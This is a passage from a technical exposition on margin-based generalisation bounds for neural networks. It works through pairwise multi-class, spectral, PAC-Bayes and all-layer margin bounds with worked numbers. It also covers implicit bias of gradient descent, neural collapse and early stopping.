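Suppose a two-class problem has unit-length feature vectors and 50,000 labelled images, of which 40,000 train the extractor and 10,000 train the probe. If the network's own head has a margin above 0.9 on all of the first 40,000, the formula gives 1.1% + 0.6% = 1.7%, but this is not a valid bound on test error because the features were learned from those same images. Now suppose the probe has margins above 0.2 on all but 3% of the 10,000 fresh images. With the threshold fixed at 0.2 in advance and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a valid bound of 3% + 10% +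 1.2% = 14.2%.

If we keep the network's own head instead of training a probe, the 10,000 images are an ordinary test set, and the error rate on them plus 1.2 percentage points is enough to bound the true error. The margin matters for the probe only because the probe's weights depend on the fresh labels.

Choosing between a few extractors loosens the bound only slightly. If someone fits probes to 100 frozen networks and keeps the best one, they can apply the bound to each with δ/100, which raises the last term from 1.2% to 1.9%. Training the extractor, however, means choosing from a continuum. The bounds for jointly trained networks differ mainly in how they measure the size of that continuum.

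### A multi-class bound built from pairs

Gao and colleagues prove a margin bound for networks with C classes by reducing the problem to pairs of classes. They first write the true risk as a sum over classes, in which class i contributes its share p_i times the probability of a mistake on that class. The network misclassifies an example of class i only if some other class j scores higher than i, so the probability of a mistake is at most the sum, over the C − 1 other classes j, of the probability that j scores higher than i.

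Each of these probabilities belongs to a two-class problem, whose score is ⟨M_i − M_j, z⟩ and whose sample is the N_i training examples of class i. A standard two-class margin bound limits it. To make all C(C − 1) limits hold together, the proof applies each with δ/(C(C − 1)). Leaving out the terms in δ, the result is

true risk ≲ margin loss + Σ_i p_i Σ_(j≠i) [ Rad(N_i)/γ_ij + √(ln log₂(4K/γ_ij)/N_i) ]

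Here the margin loss is also a sum over pairs, and K is the largest possible score difference. Rad(N_i) is the Rademacher complexity, on N_i examples, of all score differences the network could produce with any head and any extractor.

The extractor is therefore in the bound, but inside a complexity that the theorem leaves unevaluated. Consider what happens if the extractor costs nothing, as it would if its features were fixed. Suppose collapse is complete, the class vectors form a simplex, and all features and class vectors have length at most ρ. A difference of two class vectors is then at most 2ρ long, so the complexity is at most 2ρ²/√N_i. The pairwise margin is ρ²C/(C − 1). With N examples spread evenly over the classes, ρ cancels, and the main term is

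(C − 1) · 2√(C/N) · (C − 1)/C = 2(C − 1)²/√(CN)

| With 50,000 examples | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per class | 5,000 | 500 |
| Main term for one pair | 0.025 | 0.089 |
| Rivals per class | 9 | 99 |
| Main term in total | 0.23 | 8.8 |

These values leave out constants. For 100 classes, the term is nearly nine times the largest possible error rate, even with the best possible placement of the features and nothing added for the extractor. Reducing it to 0.23 would take about 73 million examples. With δ = 0.05, the other terms add about 0.38 for ten classes and 16 for a hundred. The total for ten classes is about 0.61, which is below the 0.9 error rate of guessing, but only because nothing is added for the extractor. If the extractor can fit any labels, the complexity is 2ρ² and a single pair contributes 1.8.

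The bound is loose partly because it adds a term for each of the 99 other classes, even though an image of a truck may plausibly be confused with only one or two of them. The main term does shrink as margins grow if the complexity stays fixed, which is how Gao and colleagues explain gains from longer training.

### Milder dependence on the number of classes

For a fixed number of examples, the sum over pairs grows roughly as C^1.5, where C is the number of classes. Theorists have proved bounds that grow much more slowly for classifiers on fixed features. According to *Multi-class SVMs* (2015), the first bounds of this kind computable from training data grew with the square of the number of classes, and later ones grew linearly. That paper obtained the first sublinear growth, which can be as slow as logarithmic under suitable regularisation. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class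 Classification* (Lei, Dogan and colleagues, 2017) obtained a logarithmic dependence for the multi-class support vector machine of Crammer and Singer, where the previous bound had a square root. If nothing else changed, going from 10 to 100 classes would multiply a logarithmic bound by 2, a square-root bound by 3.2, and the main term of the pair bound by 38.

The improvement relies on the fact that if no score changes by more than a, the margin changes by at most 2a, regardless of the number of classes. A proof that uses this fact needs to control only the largest change in any score, instead of treating each score separately and adding up the changes.

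The bound can still depend on the number of classes through the norm of the head. For example, if a regulariser limits the Frobenius norm of the whole head, that limit must be at least √C to allow C class vectors of length one. The bound multiplies this norm by a logarithmic factor, so it grows faster with C than that factor alone.

Unequal class sizes are a separate difficulty. In the pair bound, the limit for one class shrinks as 1/√N_i, so it is ten times looser for a class with 50 images than for one with 5,000. This has little effect on the overall risk, because rare classes have small shares p_i. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) studies the balanced loss, which divides each mistake by the frequency of the true class so that all classes count equally. The paper proposes two families of training losses. GLA adds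 a term based on the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's score. GCA weights each example by the inverse frequency of its class and divides the scores by a margin parameter for that class.

GLA and GCA both have margin bounds. GLA's depend on 1/p_min, where p_min is the frequency of the rarest class, and GCA's are more favourable. Cortes and colleagues also bound how far the balanced loss can be from its optimum when the training loss is nearly optimal. This second bound scales as at least 1/p_min for GLA and as 1/√p_min for GCA. If the rarest class makes up 0.1% of the data, these factors are 1,000 and about 32.

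GLA has the weaker guarantee, but in experiments on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 it did better than GCA in one case and about equally well in the other. When the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, the average error per class was 27.2% with cross-entropy, 21.9% with GCA and 20.7% with GLA. When it had 1,000 times as many, the errors were 24.6%, 20.2% and 20.4%.

### Charging for every layer

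Bartlett and colleagues give a bound that includes the cost of the extractor in a form one can compute from the weights. For each layer i, let s_i be its spectral norm, and let b_i be the sum, over the units in the layer, of the distance between the unit's weight vector and a reference vector chosen before training. The reference can be zero, or the identity map for networks such as ResNets, whose layers add a correction to their input. The spectral complexity of a network with L layers is

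S = (s_1 · s_2 · … · s_L) · [(b_1/s_1)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

This form is for activation functions such as ReLU, which never enlarge a difference between two inputs. If B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, then with high probability every network and every γ satisfy

true risk ≲ margin loss at γ + B · S/(γ√n)

up to constants, logarithms and the usual term in δ. The bound has the same form as the one for fixed features, with B · S in place of R. The quantity that divides the margin is thus the length of the inputs times the spectral complexity.

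The proof replaces each layer's weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. The error this causes in an early layer passes through all later layers, and each can multiply it by at most that layer's spectral norm, which is why the bound contains a product of spectral norms. The number of possible networks is the product of the lengths of the layers' lists, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those lengths. This gives the sum in the second factor.

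The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of classes, as Bartlett and colleagues point out, because the proof covers all scores at once. It does depend on that number implicitly, through the head's ratio b/s. For a head of C unit vectors in a simplex arrangement with a reference of zero, b is C and s is close to 1, so the ratio is about C.

The bound is large for a network with ten layers of 500 units, where each unit's weight vector has length one and each layer has a spectral norm of 2, which is about what random weights give. For simplicity, the head, which is one of the ten layers, is treated like the others. With references of zero, every ratio b/s is 250 and the second factor of S is about 7,900. The score vector has length at most B times the product of the spectral norms, so no margin can exceed √2 times that. Even if every training example reached this maximum, the bound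 for 50,000 examples would be 7,900/√100,000, or about 25. Trained networks have more structure than random ones, which lowers the second factor, but their margins are also smaller than the maximum.

Bartlett and colleagues use their bound to compare networks, not to limit the error of a single network. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with AlexNet, the product of the spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error, for true labels and for random ones. Late in training, the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, and dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

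Bartlett and colleagues also compared normalised margins across datasets. Margins for MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, were far larger than those for CIFAR-10. With random labels, however, the MNIST margins were smaller than those for CIFAR-10 with true labels. Margins for CIFAR-100 with true labels were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, which Bartlett and colleagues regard as consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 has real classes that a network can learn, unlike CIFAR-10 with random labels, so two datasets with equal normalised margins can have different test errors.

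### Adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) derive a similar bound more simply in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to classifiers whose weights are drawn at random. They use two distributions over the weights, a prior fixed before training and another chosen after it. The bound increases with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much the second distribution differs from the prior.

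Here the prior is Gaussian noise around zero, and the second distribution is the same noise around the trained weights. Their divergence is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so more noise means a smaller cost. The margin determines how much noise is allowed. If the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, it changes a difference between two scores by less than γ/2, and an example with a margin above γ stays correctly classified. The proof shows that noise matrices U_i change the scores by at most about

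e · B · (s_1 · … · s_L) · (‖U_1‖/s_1 + … + ‖U_L‖/s_L)

where ‖U_i‖ is the spectral norm of the noise in layer i. For layers of width h, that norm is about σ√h, up to a logarithm. Solving for the largest permitted σ and inserting it into the cost gives a bound in which the margin is divided by

B · (s_1 · … · s_L) · L√h · √(F_1²/s_1² + … + F_L²/s_L²)

up to logarithms, where F_i is the Frobenius norm of layer i. Each ratio F²/s² lies between 1 and the rank of the matrix, and it is small if a few directions account for most of the weights.

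The final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues is never worse than the PAC-Bayes bound, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge, and the two agree when all units in a layer have equally long weight vectors. Both give 25 in the case above. If every weight matrix in that network had rank one, the PAC-Bayes value would still be 2.2. The PAC-Bayes bound improves on counting parameters only if the ratio F²/s² is below about h/L, or 50 in this case. Neyshabur and colleagues also note that a PAC-Bayes bound Dziugaite and Roy evaluated numerically is much tighter than either and is not vacuous. That bound applies to networks with random noise in their weights and gives no general formula in terms of margins and norms.

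Much of the looseness comes from treating all directions of noise alike. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses small noise in directions that affect the scores and larger noise in others. To first order, a network with C outputs responds to at most C independent directions of change in a layer's weights. One version uses this fact to replace the √h in the older bound with √C, up to logarithms. For ten classes and a width of 500, the value falls from 25 to 3.5.

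The bound has to hold for all inputs, but the C directions that matter generally differ from one input to another. Yi and colleagues say that each version of the bound is valid for networks whose sensitivity fits the assumed structure, so the gain depends on that fit. Other networks need a version with h in place of √h, which is worse than the 2017 bound for wide layers. Yi and colleagues compare formulas, not values computed on trained networks.

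### Perturbing every layer at once

The product of spectral norms is a worst case that real inputs rarely approach. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid it by changing the definition of the margin. They add a perturbation δ_i to the output of every layer, scaled by the length of that layer's input. The all-layer margin m of an example is the smallest value of

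√(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²)

that makes the network misclassify it. For a linear classifier with two classes and inputs of length one, m is the ordinary margin on every correctly classified example.

For networks without training errors, the bound is

true risk ≲ (c_1 + … + c_L)/√n · √(average of 1/m²)

up to a factor of (ln n)² and smaller terms. The number c_i measures the complexity of layer i alone, and for a weight matrix it is at most about √h times the Frobenius norm. The costs of the layers add up instead of multiplying, and their sum divides the all-layer margin.

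When two networks differ, the difference at each layer can be written as a perturbation of that layer in the second network. Their all-layer margins therefore differ by at most the square root of the sum of squared differences between their layers, with no product of norms. The ordinary margin lacks this property because a small change in an early layer can grow on its way to the output.

The stretching still matters because it affects m. To first order, m is at least the ordinary margin divided by a combination of the length of each layer's input and how strongly the scores respond to a change in that layer's output, both measured at the same example. Earlier bounds of this type combined the smallest margin, the longest hidden vector and the strongest response in the whole training set, although these could come from three different images. Averaging 1/m² also reduces the effect of outliers.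 If 50,000 examples have m = 0.1 and one of them drops to 0.001, the average rises from 100 to 120, while a bound based on the smallest margin becomes 100 times larger.

The bound is still vacuous for the ten-layer network. A perturbation that cancels the head's output is no longer than the head's spectral norm, so m cannot exceed 2. With each c_i equal to 500, the bound is at least 5,000/(2√50,000), or about 11.

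| Bound | What divides the margin, apart from logarithms | Best-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | Input length, product of spectral norms, and sum of the ratios b/s to the power 2/3, raised to 3/2 | 25 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Input length, product of spectral norms, L√h, and root of the summed ratios F²/s² | 25 |
| Yi and colleagues, low-rank version | The same, with √C in place of √h | 3.5 |
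| Wei and Ma | Sum of the layers' complexities (divides the all-layer margin) | 11 |

All four values are calculated with constants set to 1, logarithms dropped and the largest conceivable margins, so the actual bounds would be larger. A different architecture could change their order.

Wei and Ma also turned their margin into a training method. At each step, the method finds perturbations of the hidden layers that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss under those perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the best validation error of a wide residual network fell from 4.15% to 3.42%. Without cropped and flipped copies of the images, it fell from 9.59% to 6.74%, and with a fifth of the labels randomised, from 9.43% to 6.72%. Each figure comes from a single run. Dropout, which perturbs hidden layers by setting random entries to zero, did not bring the same improvement. The results suggest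 that stability in all layers is worth training for, even though the bound is far too large to predict these error rates.

### Matching one half of the data to the other

Another approach measures the features instead of the weights. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) replaces Rademacher complexity with the k-variance, which measures the distance between two random subsets of the data. To compute it, one draws two independent sets of k examples, pairs each example in one set with an example in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible, and averages that total over many draws. The bound divides the margin by the k-variance, which is small when features form tight clusters or vary in only a few directions.

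The resulting normalised margins are easy to estimate, and they correlated well, in the statistical sense, with the generalisation error of networks from a public competition on predicting that error. A measure can rank networks correctly even if the bound it comes from is above 1, so this result does not settle whether the bound is vacuous. Computing the k-variance on training images also brings back the original problem, because if an extractor has collapsed each class to a point, the distance between matched examples within a class is zero whether the labels are real or random.

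How closely a sample's features match their source depends on their intrinsic dimension d, roughly the number of directions in which they vary locally. Yu and colleagues use a result that the distance between a sample of n points and its source shrinks about as n^(−1/d). For 5,000 examples, this factor is 0.06 if d is 3 and 0.43 if d is 10. The bound they derive from this applies to a fixed, already trained network and multiplies the distance by the sensitivity of the later layers.

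Their theorem adds no penalty for learning the extractor because it requires examples that were not used in training. With n such examples, however, an ordinary test-set argument limits the gap in error rates to about 1/√n, regardless of dimension. Their experiments measure the gap between training and test loss, which the theorem does not cover for a network fitted to the training set. The result is therefore better evidence for how the geometry of features could matter than for the size of the gap after training.

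### New classes

Frozen features are often most useful for classes that the network has never seen. In few-shot learning, a person supplies perhaps five labelled examples of each new class, and a simple classifier on the frozen features has to recognise other examples of those classes. The network has no class vectors or training margins for the new classes. One could fit a new head, but the fixed-feature bound on its error is too loose to be useful. For two classes with five examples each, the bound's middle term is 2/√10, or 63%, even with the largest possible margin.

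*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) uses the spread of each class relative to the distance between classes instead. If v_i is the mean squared distance of class i's features from their mean μ_i, the class-distance normalised variance of two classes is

V_ij = (v_i + v_j)/(2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²)

V_ij bounds the error of a classifier that assigns each example to the nearer of the two class means, which are D apart. An example of class i is misclassified only if its feature vector deviates from μ_i by at least D/2 in the direction of μ_j. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most 4v_i/D². Averaged over the two classes, the error is at most 4V_ij, or 4% when V_ij is 0.01. If the means have to be estimated from five labelled examples per class, each estimate has a mean squared error of v_i/5, which adds to the risk.

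Like a normalised margin, V does not depend on scale. Shrinking all features tenfold divides the variances by 100 and leaves V unchanged. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) points out that the original definition of collapse requires only that the within-class variance go to zero. The relative variance also goes to zero only if the class means stay well separated, as they do in a simplex of fixed size. Because V compares two classes at a time, it can reveal a close pair, such as cats and dogs, that would be hidden by averaging over all classes.

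The extension to new classes assumes that the classes themselves are random draws from a larger population. If V is small for most pairs of training classes, it should also be small for most pairs of new ones, as long as the network was trained on enough classes and its extractor is not too complex. The 2021 paper tested this on image and character datasets by varying the number of training classes and measuring accuracy with 1, 5, 10 and 20 examples per new class. Another measure, the within-class variation divided by the variation between all class means, behaved much like V.

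Collapse on the training examples can also come from memorising them, so the relevant V is the one measured on new examples and new classes. We can estimate it from held-out classes with many labelled images and use that estimate for classes with only a few. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two groups of classes are alike. An extractor trained on animals may separate new kinds of animal well but still confuse types of X-ray.

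## Does further training enlarge margins, and does that explain later gains?

Networks often become slightly more accurate on new data after they classify every training example correctly. Their margins grow over the same period, which suggests that larger margins cause the improvement. But some of that growth comes from lengthening the weight vector, which changes no predictions, so the explanation works only if normalised margins rise too. Theorists have proved that they do for several kinds of classifier. In the most direct experiment, however, test accuracy did not rise with normalised margins.

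### How large the later gains are

For *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from the first epoch with zero training error to the last epoch.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
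|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

The median change in accuracy is a gain of 0.35 points, and the mean is a gain of 0.50. Accuracy fell in three of the 21 cases, and the three largest gains make up more than four fifths of the net total. DenseNet's gain on CIFAR-10 is five test images out of 10,000.

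The design also favours the last epoch. For each case the researchers tried 10 or 25 learning rates (which set the size of the training steps) and kept the run with the lowest test error at the end. They also twice cut the learning rate tenfold during training. If a cut came after the training error had reached zero, it may account for part of the gain.

### Why raw margins must grow

Let m be the smallest margin in the training set. As explained earlier, the worst pair of classes alone contributes at least ln(1 + e^(−m)) to the total cross-entropy loss ℓ. Solving for m gives

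m ≥ −ln(e^ℓ − 1)

For small ℓ the right side is close to ln(1/ℓ), so every margin goes to infinity if ℓ goes to zero. Gao and colleagues prove this for the unconstrained features model, but the argument works for any classifier with this loss.

The guaranteed margin grows slowly as the total loss falls, from 4.6 at a loss of 0.01 to 9.2 at 0.0001. Papers usually report the average loss, which can be tiny even when the total is not. For example, an average of 0.00003 over 50,000 examples is a total of 1.5, which is too large to guarantee even a positive margin.

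### Why longer weights explain nothing

Gao and colleagues attribute the later gains to this growth, because larger pairwise margins tighten their multi-class bound. But the complexity term in that bound is computed for a set of networks chosen in advance, whose score differences are at most K. Margins that grow without limit eventually exceed any K. Enlarging the set to allow score differences ten times as large multiplies both K and the complexity by ten, which cancels a tenfold increase in the margins.

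Even when the set is fixed, tightening the bound by lengthening the class vectors cannot explain any improvement in test error. Suppose a network has just reached zero training error, and its class vectors are then multiplied by ten. If the set contains both versions, the bound's main term is ten times smaller for the version with longer vectors. But both versions make the same predictions and have the same test error, so the smaller bound already applied to the original network.

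The experiments by Gao and colleagues do not settle the question, because they plot only the smallest raw margin. This margin rose as the loss fell in three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All three used weight decay, which stops the weights from growing without bound and so keeps the loss above zero.

There is indirect evidence that one kind of normalised margin rose in the networks of Papyan, Han and Donoho. Neural collapse continued after the training error reached zero, and it tends to raise the margin divided by the lengths of the feature and class vectors. But this normalisation doesn't account for the feature extractor, and a flexible enough extractor could produce the same margins on random labels.

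The unconstrained features model has a related weakness in that it does not account for the distribution of the data, so Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, consider it unsuitable for relating collapse to test error. They study a three-layer network trained with squared error and prove that, for some well-separated classes, it can reach collapsed features and a vanishing test loss together. This does not show that one causes the other.

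### Linear classifiers approach the widest margin

For a linear classifier on fixed features, continued training raises the normalised margin. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent on separable data approaches the direction of the hard-margin SVM, although the loss has no explicit margin term. Researchers call a preference that comes from the training method an implicit bias.

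This happens because cross-entropy gives more weight to examples with smaller margins. Each step of gradient descent adds to w a weighted sum of the vectors y_i z_i, and the weight of an example with a large margin m is close to e^(−m). As w gets longer, the examples with the smallest margins therefore dominate the sum more and more, as they do in training at a low temperature. Eventually only the examples nearest to the boundary contribute, so w comes to point along a nonnegative combination of their vectors, like the SVM's solution.

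After t steps,

w(t) = v ln t + remainder

where v is the SVM's vector. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t. The gap between the current normalised margin and the widest possible one shrinks as 1/ln t, whereas the training loss shrinks as 1/t. To halve the margin gap, one must square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

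At this rate, ordinary training would change the margin very little. A network trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images takes about 390 steps per epoch. If the rate for linear models applied to it, the remaining gap would shrink by only about a tenth between epochs 100 and 350. Deep networks also change their features, so their margins may change faster.

The same formula explains why test loss can rise while test error falls. If the SVM's vector misclassifies a test example with a margin of −0.5, the loss on that example is about 0.5 ln t, or 3.5 after a thousand steps and 6.9 after a million. The loss grows because the weights get longer, even though the mistake is the same. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the validation error (the error on held-out examples) rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop.

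They illustrate this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of the drop in error came before the network had fitted the training data. At epoch 400, when the training error was still 0.07%, the validation error was already 9.1%. It fell by only 0.02 percentage points between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, and the training error was zero at both.

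With several classes, the class vectors approach the solution of a multi-class SVM, which minimises their total squared length while keeping every score difference at 1 or more. The theorem applies to a network's last layer if the features stop changing during training and the head can separate them.

### Deep networks

In a deep network the features and the head change together, so the margin is no longer a linear function of the weights. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies every score by c^L. ReLU networks with L layers and no constant terms are an example. The normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the list of all weights.

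This quantity can fall briefly during training, so Lyu and Li track a smoothed version,

ln(1/ℓ)/‖θ‖^L

where ℓ is now the sum of e^(−m) over the training examples. The sum is at least its largest term and at most N times that term, so ln(1/ℓ) is never more than ln N below the smallest margin. For 50,000 examples ln N is about 10.8, and dividing by ‖θ‖^L makes the difference vanish as the weights grow.

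They prove that the smoothed margin never falls once ℓ is below 1, which already guarantees zero training error. The proof takes training in infinitely small steps and splits each step into one part that lengthens θ and another that turns it. Lengthening alone cannot lower the smoothed margin. Turning lowers the loss by more than the added length would, and this raises the margin:

growth rate of ln(smoothed margin) ≥ L · (turning speed)² / (growth rate of ln ‖θ‖)

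The normalised margin therefore tends to increase, but it may not reach its largest possible value. Lyu and Li show that any direction that θ approaches satisfies the KKT conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a widest margin. These conditions guarantee the widest margin for linear classifiers, but a deep network can satisfy them with a narrower margin.

Many modern networks are not homogeneous. For example, a network with a skip connection can compute the score a·x + a·ReLU(b·x), where a and b are weights. Doubling both weights doubles the first term and quadruples the second. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks whose departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than their scores can. These include many networks with skip connections or smooth activation functions. Once the training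 loss falls below a threshold, which is lower for networks further from homogeneity, a modified margin increases and approximates the normalised margin more and more closely, and the direction of the weights converges.

The limit satisfies the KKT conditions for a simplified network that keeps only the highest-degree terms. In the example, this network is a·ReLU(b·x), without the skip connection. At the weight sizes that training reaches in practice, the lower-degree terms may still matter a good deal.

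None of these theorems shows that the normalised margins in the generalisation bounds must rise. Lyu and Li divide the margin by a power of the norm of the full weight vector, whereas the bound by Bartlett and colleagues divides it by a spectral complexity, so one normalised margin can rise without the other rising.

### A larger normalised margin without better test accuracy

Lyu and Li also trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. They raised the learning rate as the loss fell to make the margin grow faster. They divided the margin by the product of the layers' norms, so scaling up the weights alone could not increase it.

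| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^(−10) | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^(−20) | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^(−120) | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−882) | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The normalised margin grew 21-fold while test accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Training accuracy was 100% throughout. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, the normalised margin also rose and test accuracy hardly changed. These results count against the claim that larger margins produce the later gains, though they don't contradict the margin bounds, which only limit the error from above. With a constant learning rate, the MNIST margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs, so the margin would grow far less in ordinary training.

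The longer training did have one benefit, as the final network withstood larger deliberate changes to its input than the network at epoch 38, on both training and test images. Papyan, Han and Donoho also found that the smallest change needed to flip a prediction typically grew after the training error reached zero.

However, distances in input space do not grow equally in all directions. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measured how far one can move from an image of a digit in a given direction before the prediction changes. Between epochs 1 and 50, the average distance rose by about two thirds, but distances shrank in the directions to which the features respond most strongly. The margin in input space is the shortest distance in any direction, so a longer average distance does not prove that the margin grew.

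Collapse is not a reliable sign of better test performance either. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings where more collapse on the training data was accompanied by worse results on new data.

### The optimiser decides which margin grows

So far we have measured the length of w by its Euclidean length. Other training methods favour wide margins under other measures of length. The methods differ even on a training set with a single example, y·z = (2, 1), when both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, and sign descent changes both weights by the same amount.

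| Method | Direction of w | Measure of length | Margin at length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | Euclidean length | 2.24 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | Sum of absolute weights | 2 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | Largest absolute weight | 3 |

Each method finds the widest margin under its own measure, so the resulting classifiers can disagree on new data. For example, the classifiers trained by gradient descent and coordinate descent give the point (1, −1.5) a positive score, while the one trained by sign descent gives it a negative score.

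All three are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among steps of a given length. Soudry and colleagues report that Gunasekar and colleagues later determined the limit of steepest descent for general norms, and that AdaBoost corresponds to coordinate descent. With small enough steps, coordinate descent reaches the widest margin measured relative to the sum of absolute weights, which is the margin used for votes in boosting. Cai and colleagues credit Tsilivis and colleagues with extending part of Lyu and Li's theory to steepest descent.

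Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Without the running averages, it would be sign descent. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Adam for two million epochs on a small dataset. The classifier fitted the data, but its direction did not approach the one with the widest Euclidean margin, whereas with gradient descent it did. For AdaGrad, a related method, the limiting direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

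Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. It replaces the averaged gradient with a matrix that has the same singular directions but stretches them all equally. Without averaging, this is steepest descent under the spectral norm, so we would expect a linear head to reach the widest margin possible for a given spectral norm. In practice, both Adam and Muon use momentum, so these idealised versions are only a guide to their behaviour.

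The values in the last column of the table cannot be compared with each other, because the measure of length also changes the complexity term of a margin bound. For d features with absolute values of at most 1, the random-sign argument for fixed features gives a complexity of at most d/√n under the largest absolute weight, √(d/n) under Euclidean length, and √(2 ln(2d)/n) under the sum of absolute weights. Sign descent's larger margin therefore comes with a larger complexity term. Which optimiser has the better bound depends on whether the label depends on a few features or on many.

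### When stopping early is better

A wide margin on wrong labels is of little use. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where running gradient descent to the maximum-margin limit does harm. Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes trained with cross-entropy. The inputs x are Gaussian, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−⟨w*, x⟩)) for some true weight vector w*. Because the labels are random, even w* misclassifies a constant share of examples. The data vary in at least as many directions as there are examples, so some w still fits every training label.

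Wu and colleagues stop gradient descent when the training loss has fallen to about that of a comparison vector, either w* or a simplified version of it. At this point the weight vector is at most about twice as long as the comparison vector. This bound on length keeps the Rademacher complexity small, so the test loss is close to the training loss. As the number of examples n grows, the stopped classifier's test loss, test error and predicted probabilities approach the best possible values. If gradient descent continues forever, the weights grow without limit, the expected test loss goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities stay wrong.

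Test error depends only on the direction of w, so longer weights alone cannot raise it. For this error, the paper proves a lower limit for cases in which w* uses few features and the number of dimensions is a constant multiple of n ln n. With high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a test error above the best possible by at least a constant times

1/√(ln n)

Halving this limit requires raising n to the fourth power, from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, the excess error is at most about n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, if the total variance of the data and the length of w* stay bounded, so halving this bound takes only 16 times as many examples. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, test loss and test error were both close to their lowest values at a suitable stopping time, then rose as training continued and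 the classifier fit all the labels.

The stopping rule needs w*, which is unknown in practice, so one would have to choose the stopping time with held-out data. The lower limit applies to every classifier with zero training error, whatever its margin. The harm comes from fitting random labels at all, so the limit does not show that a classifier gets worse as its margin grows after it reaches zero training error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the maximum-margin classifier does even worse than this limit implies. They also point to other high-dimensional settings in which maximum-margin classifiers do well despite noisy labels.

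Early stopping has much the same effect as weight decay. Wu and colleagues compare gradient descent after t steps of size η with the solution that minimises the training loss plus ‖w‖²/(2ηt). The two weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. Papyan, Han and Donoho trained all their networks with weight decay, so the later gains are not evidence that training all the way to the maximum-margin limit helps.

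## Do networks with equal margins have equal test error?

Networks with equal margins can have very different test errors. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe extra layers that replace a network's feature vector with a vector that has a 1 in the position of the predicted class and 0 everywhere else. If we add these layers, and a head that reads off the entries, to the two Inception networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, both have a margin of exactly 1 on every training example and the same perpendicular unit vectors as class vectors. Their predictions don't change, so the test error is still about 11% for the network trained on true labels and about 90% for the one trained on random labels.

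Ordinary networks do not contain such layers, so a more useful question is whether networks trained on the same data, in the same way and towards the same margins, have different test errors.

### Rotated and reordered class vectors

In *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, Gao and colleagues compared networks whose class vectors had the same set of correlations. They took one arrangement of class vectors and made ten rotated copies, which keep every correlation the same, and ten reordered copies, which assign the same vectors to different classes. For each copy, they fixed the head and trained the rest of the network for 200 epochs. They used the same random seed every time, so the initial weights, batches and random image flips were identical.

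The features had six dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100, too few for a simplex. Training accuracy was at or very near 100% throughout, and the training losses were almost identical. The table shows the gap between the best and worst test accuracy among ten networks, in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

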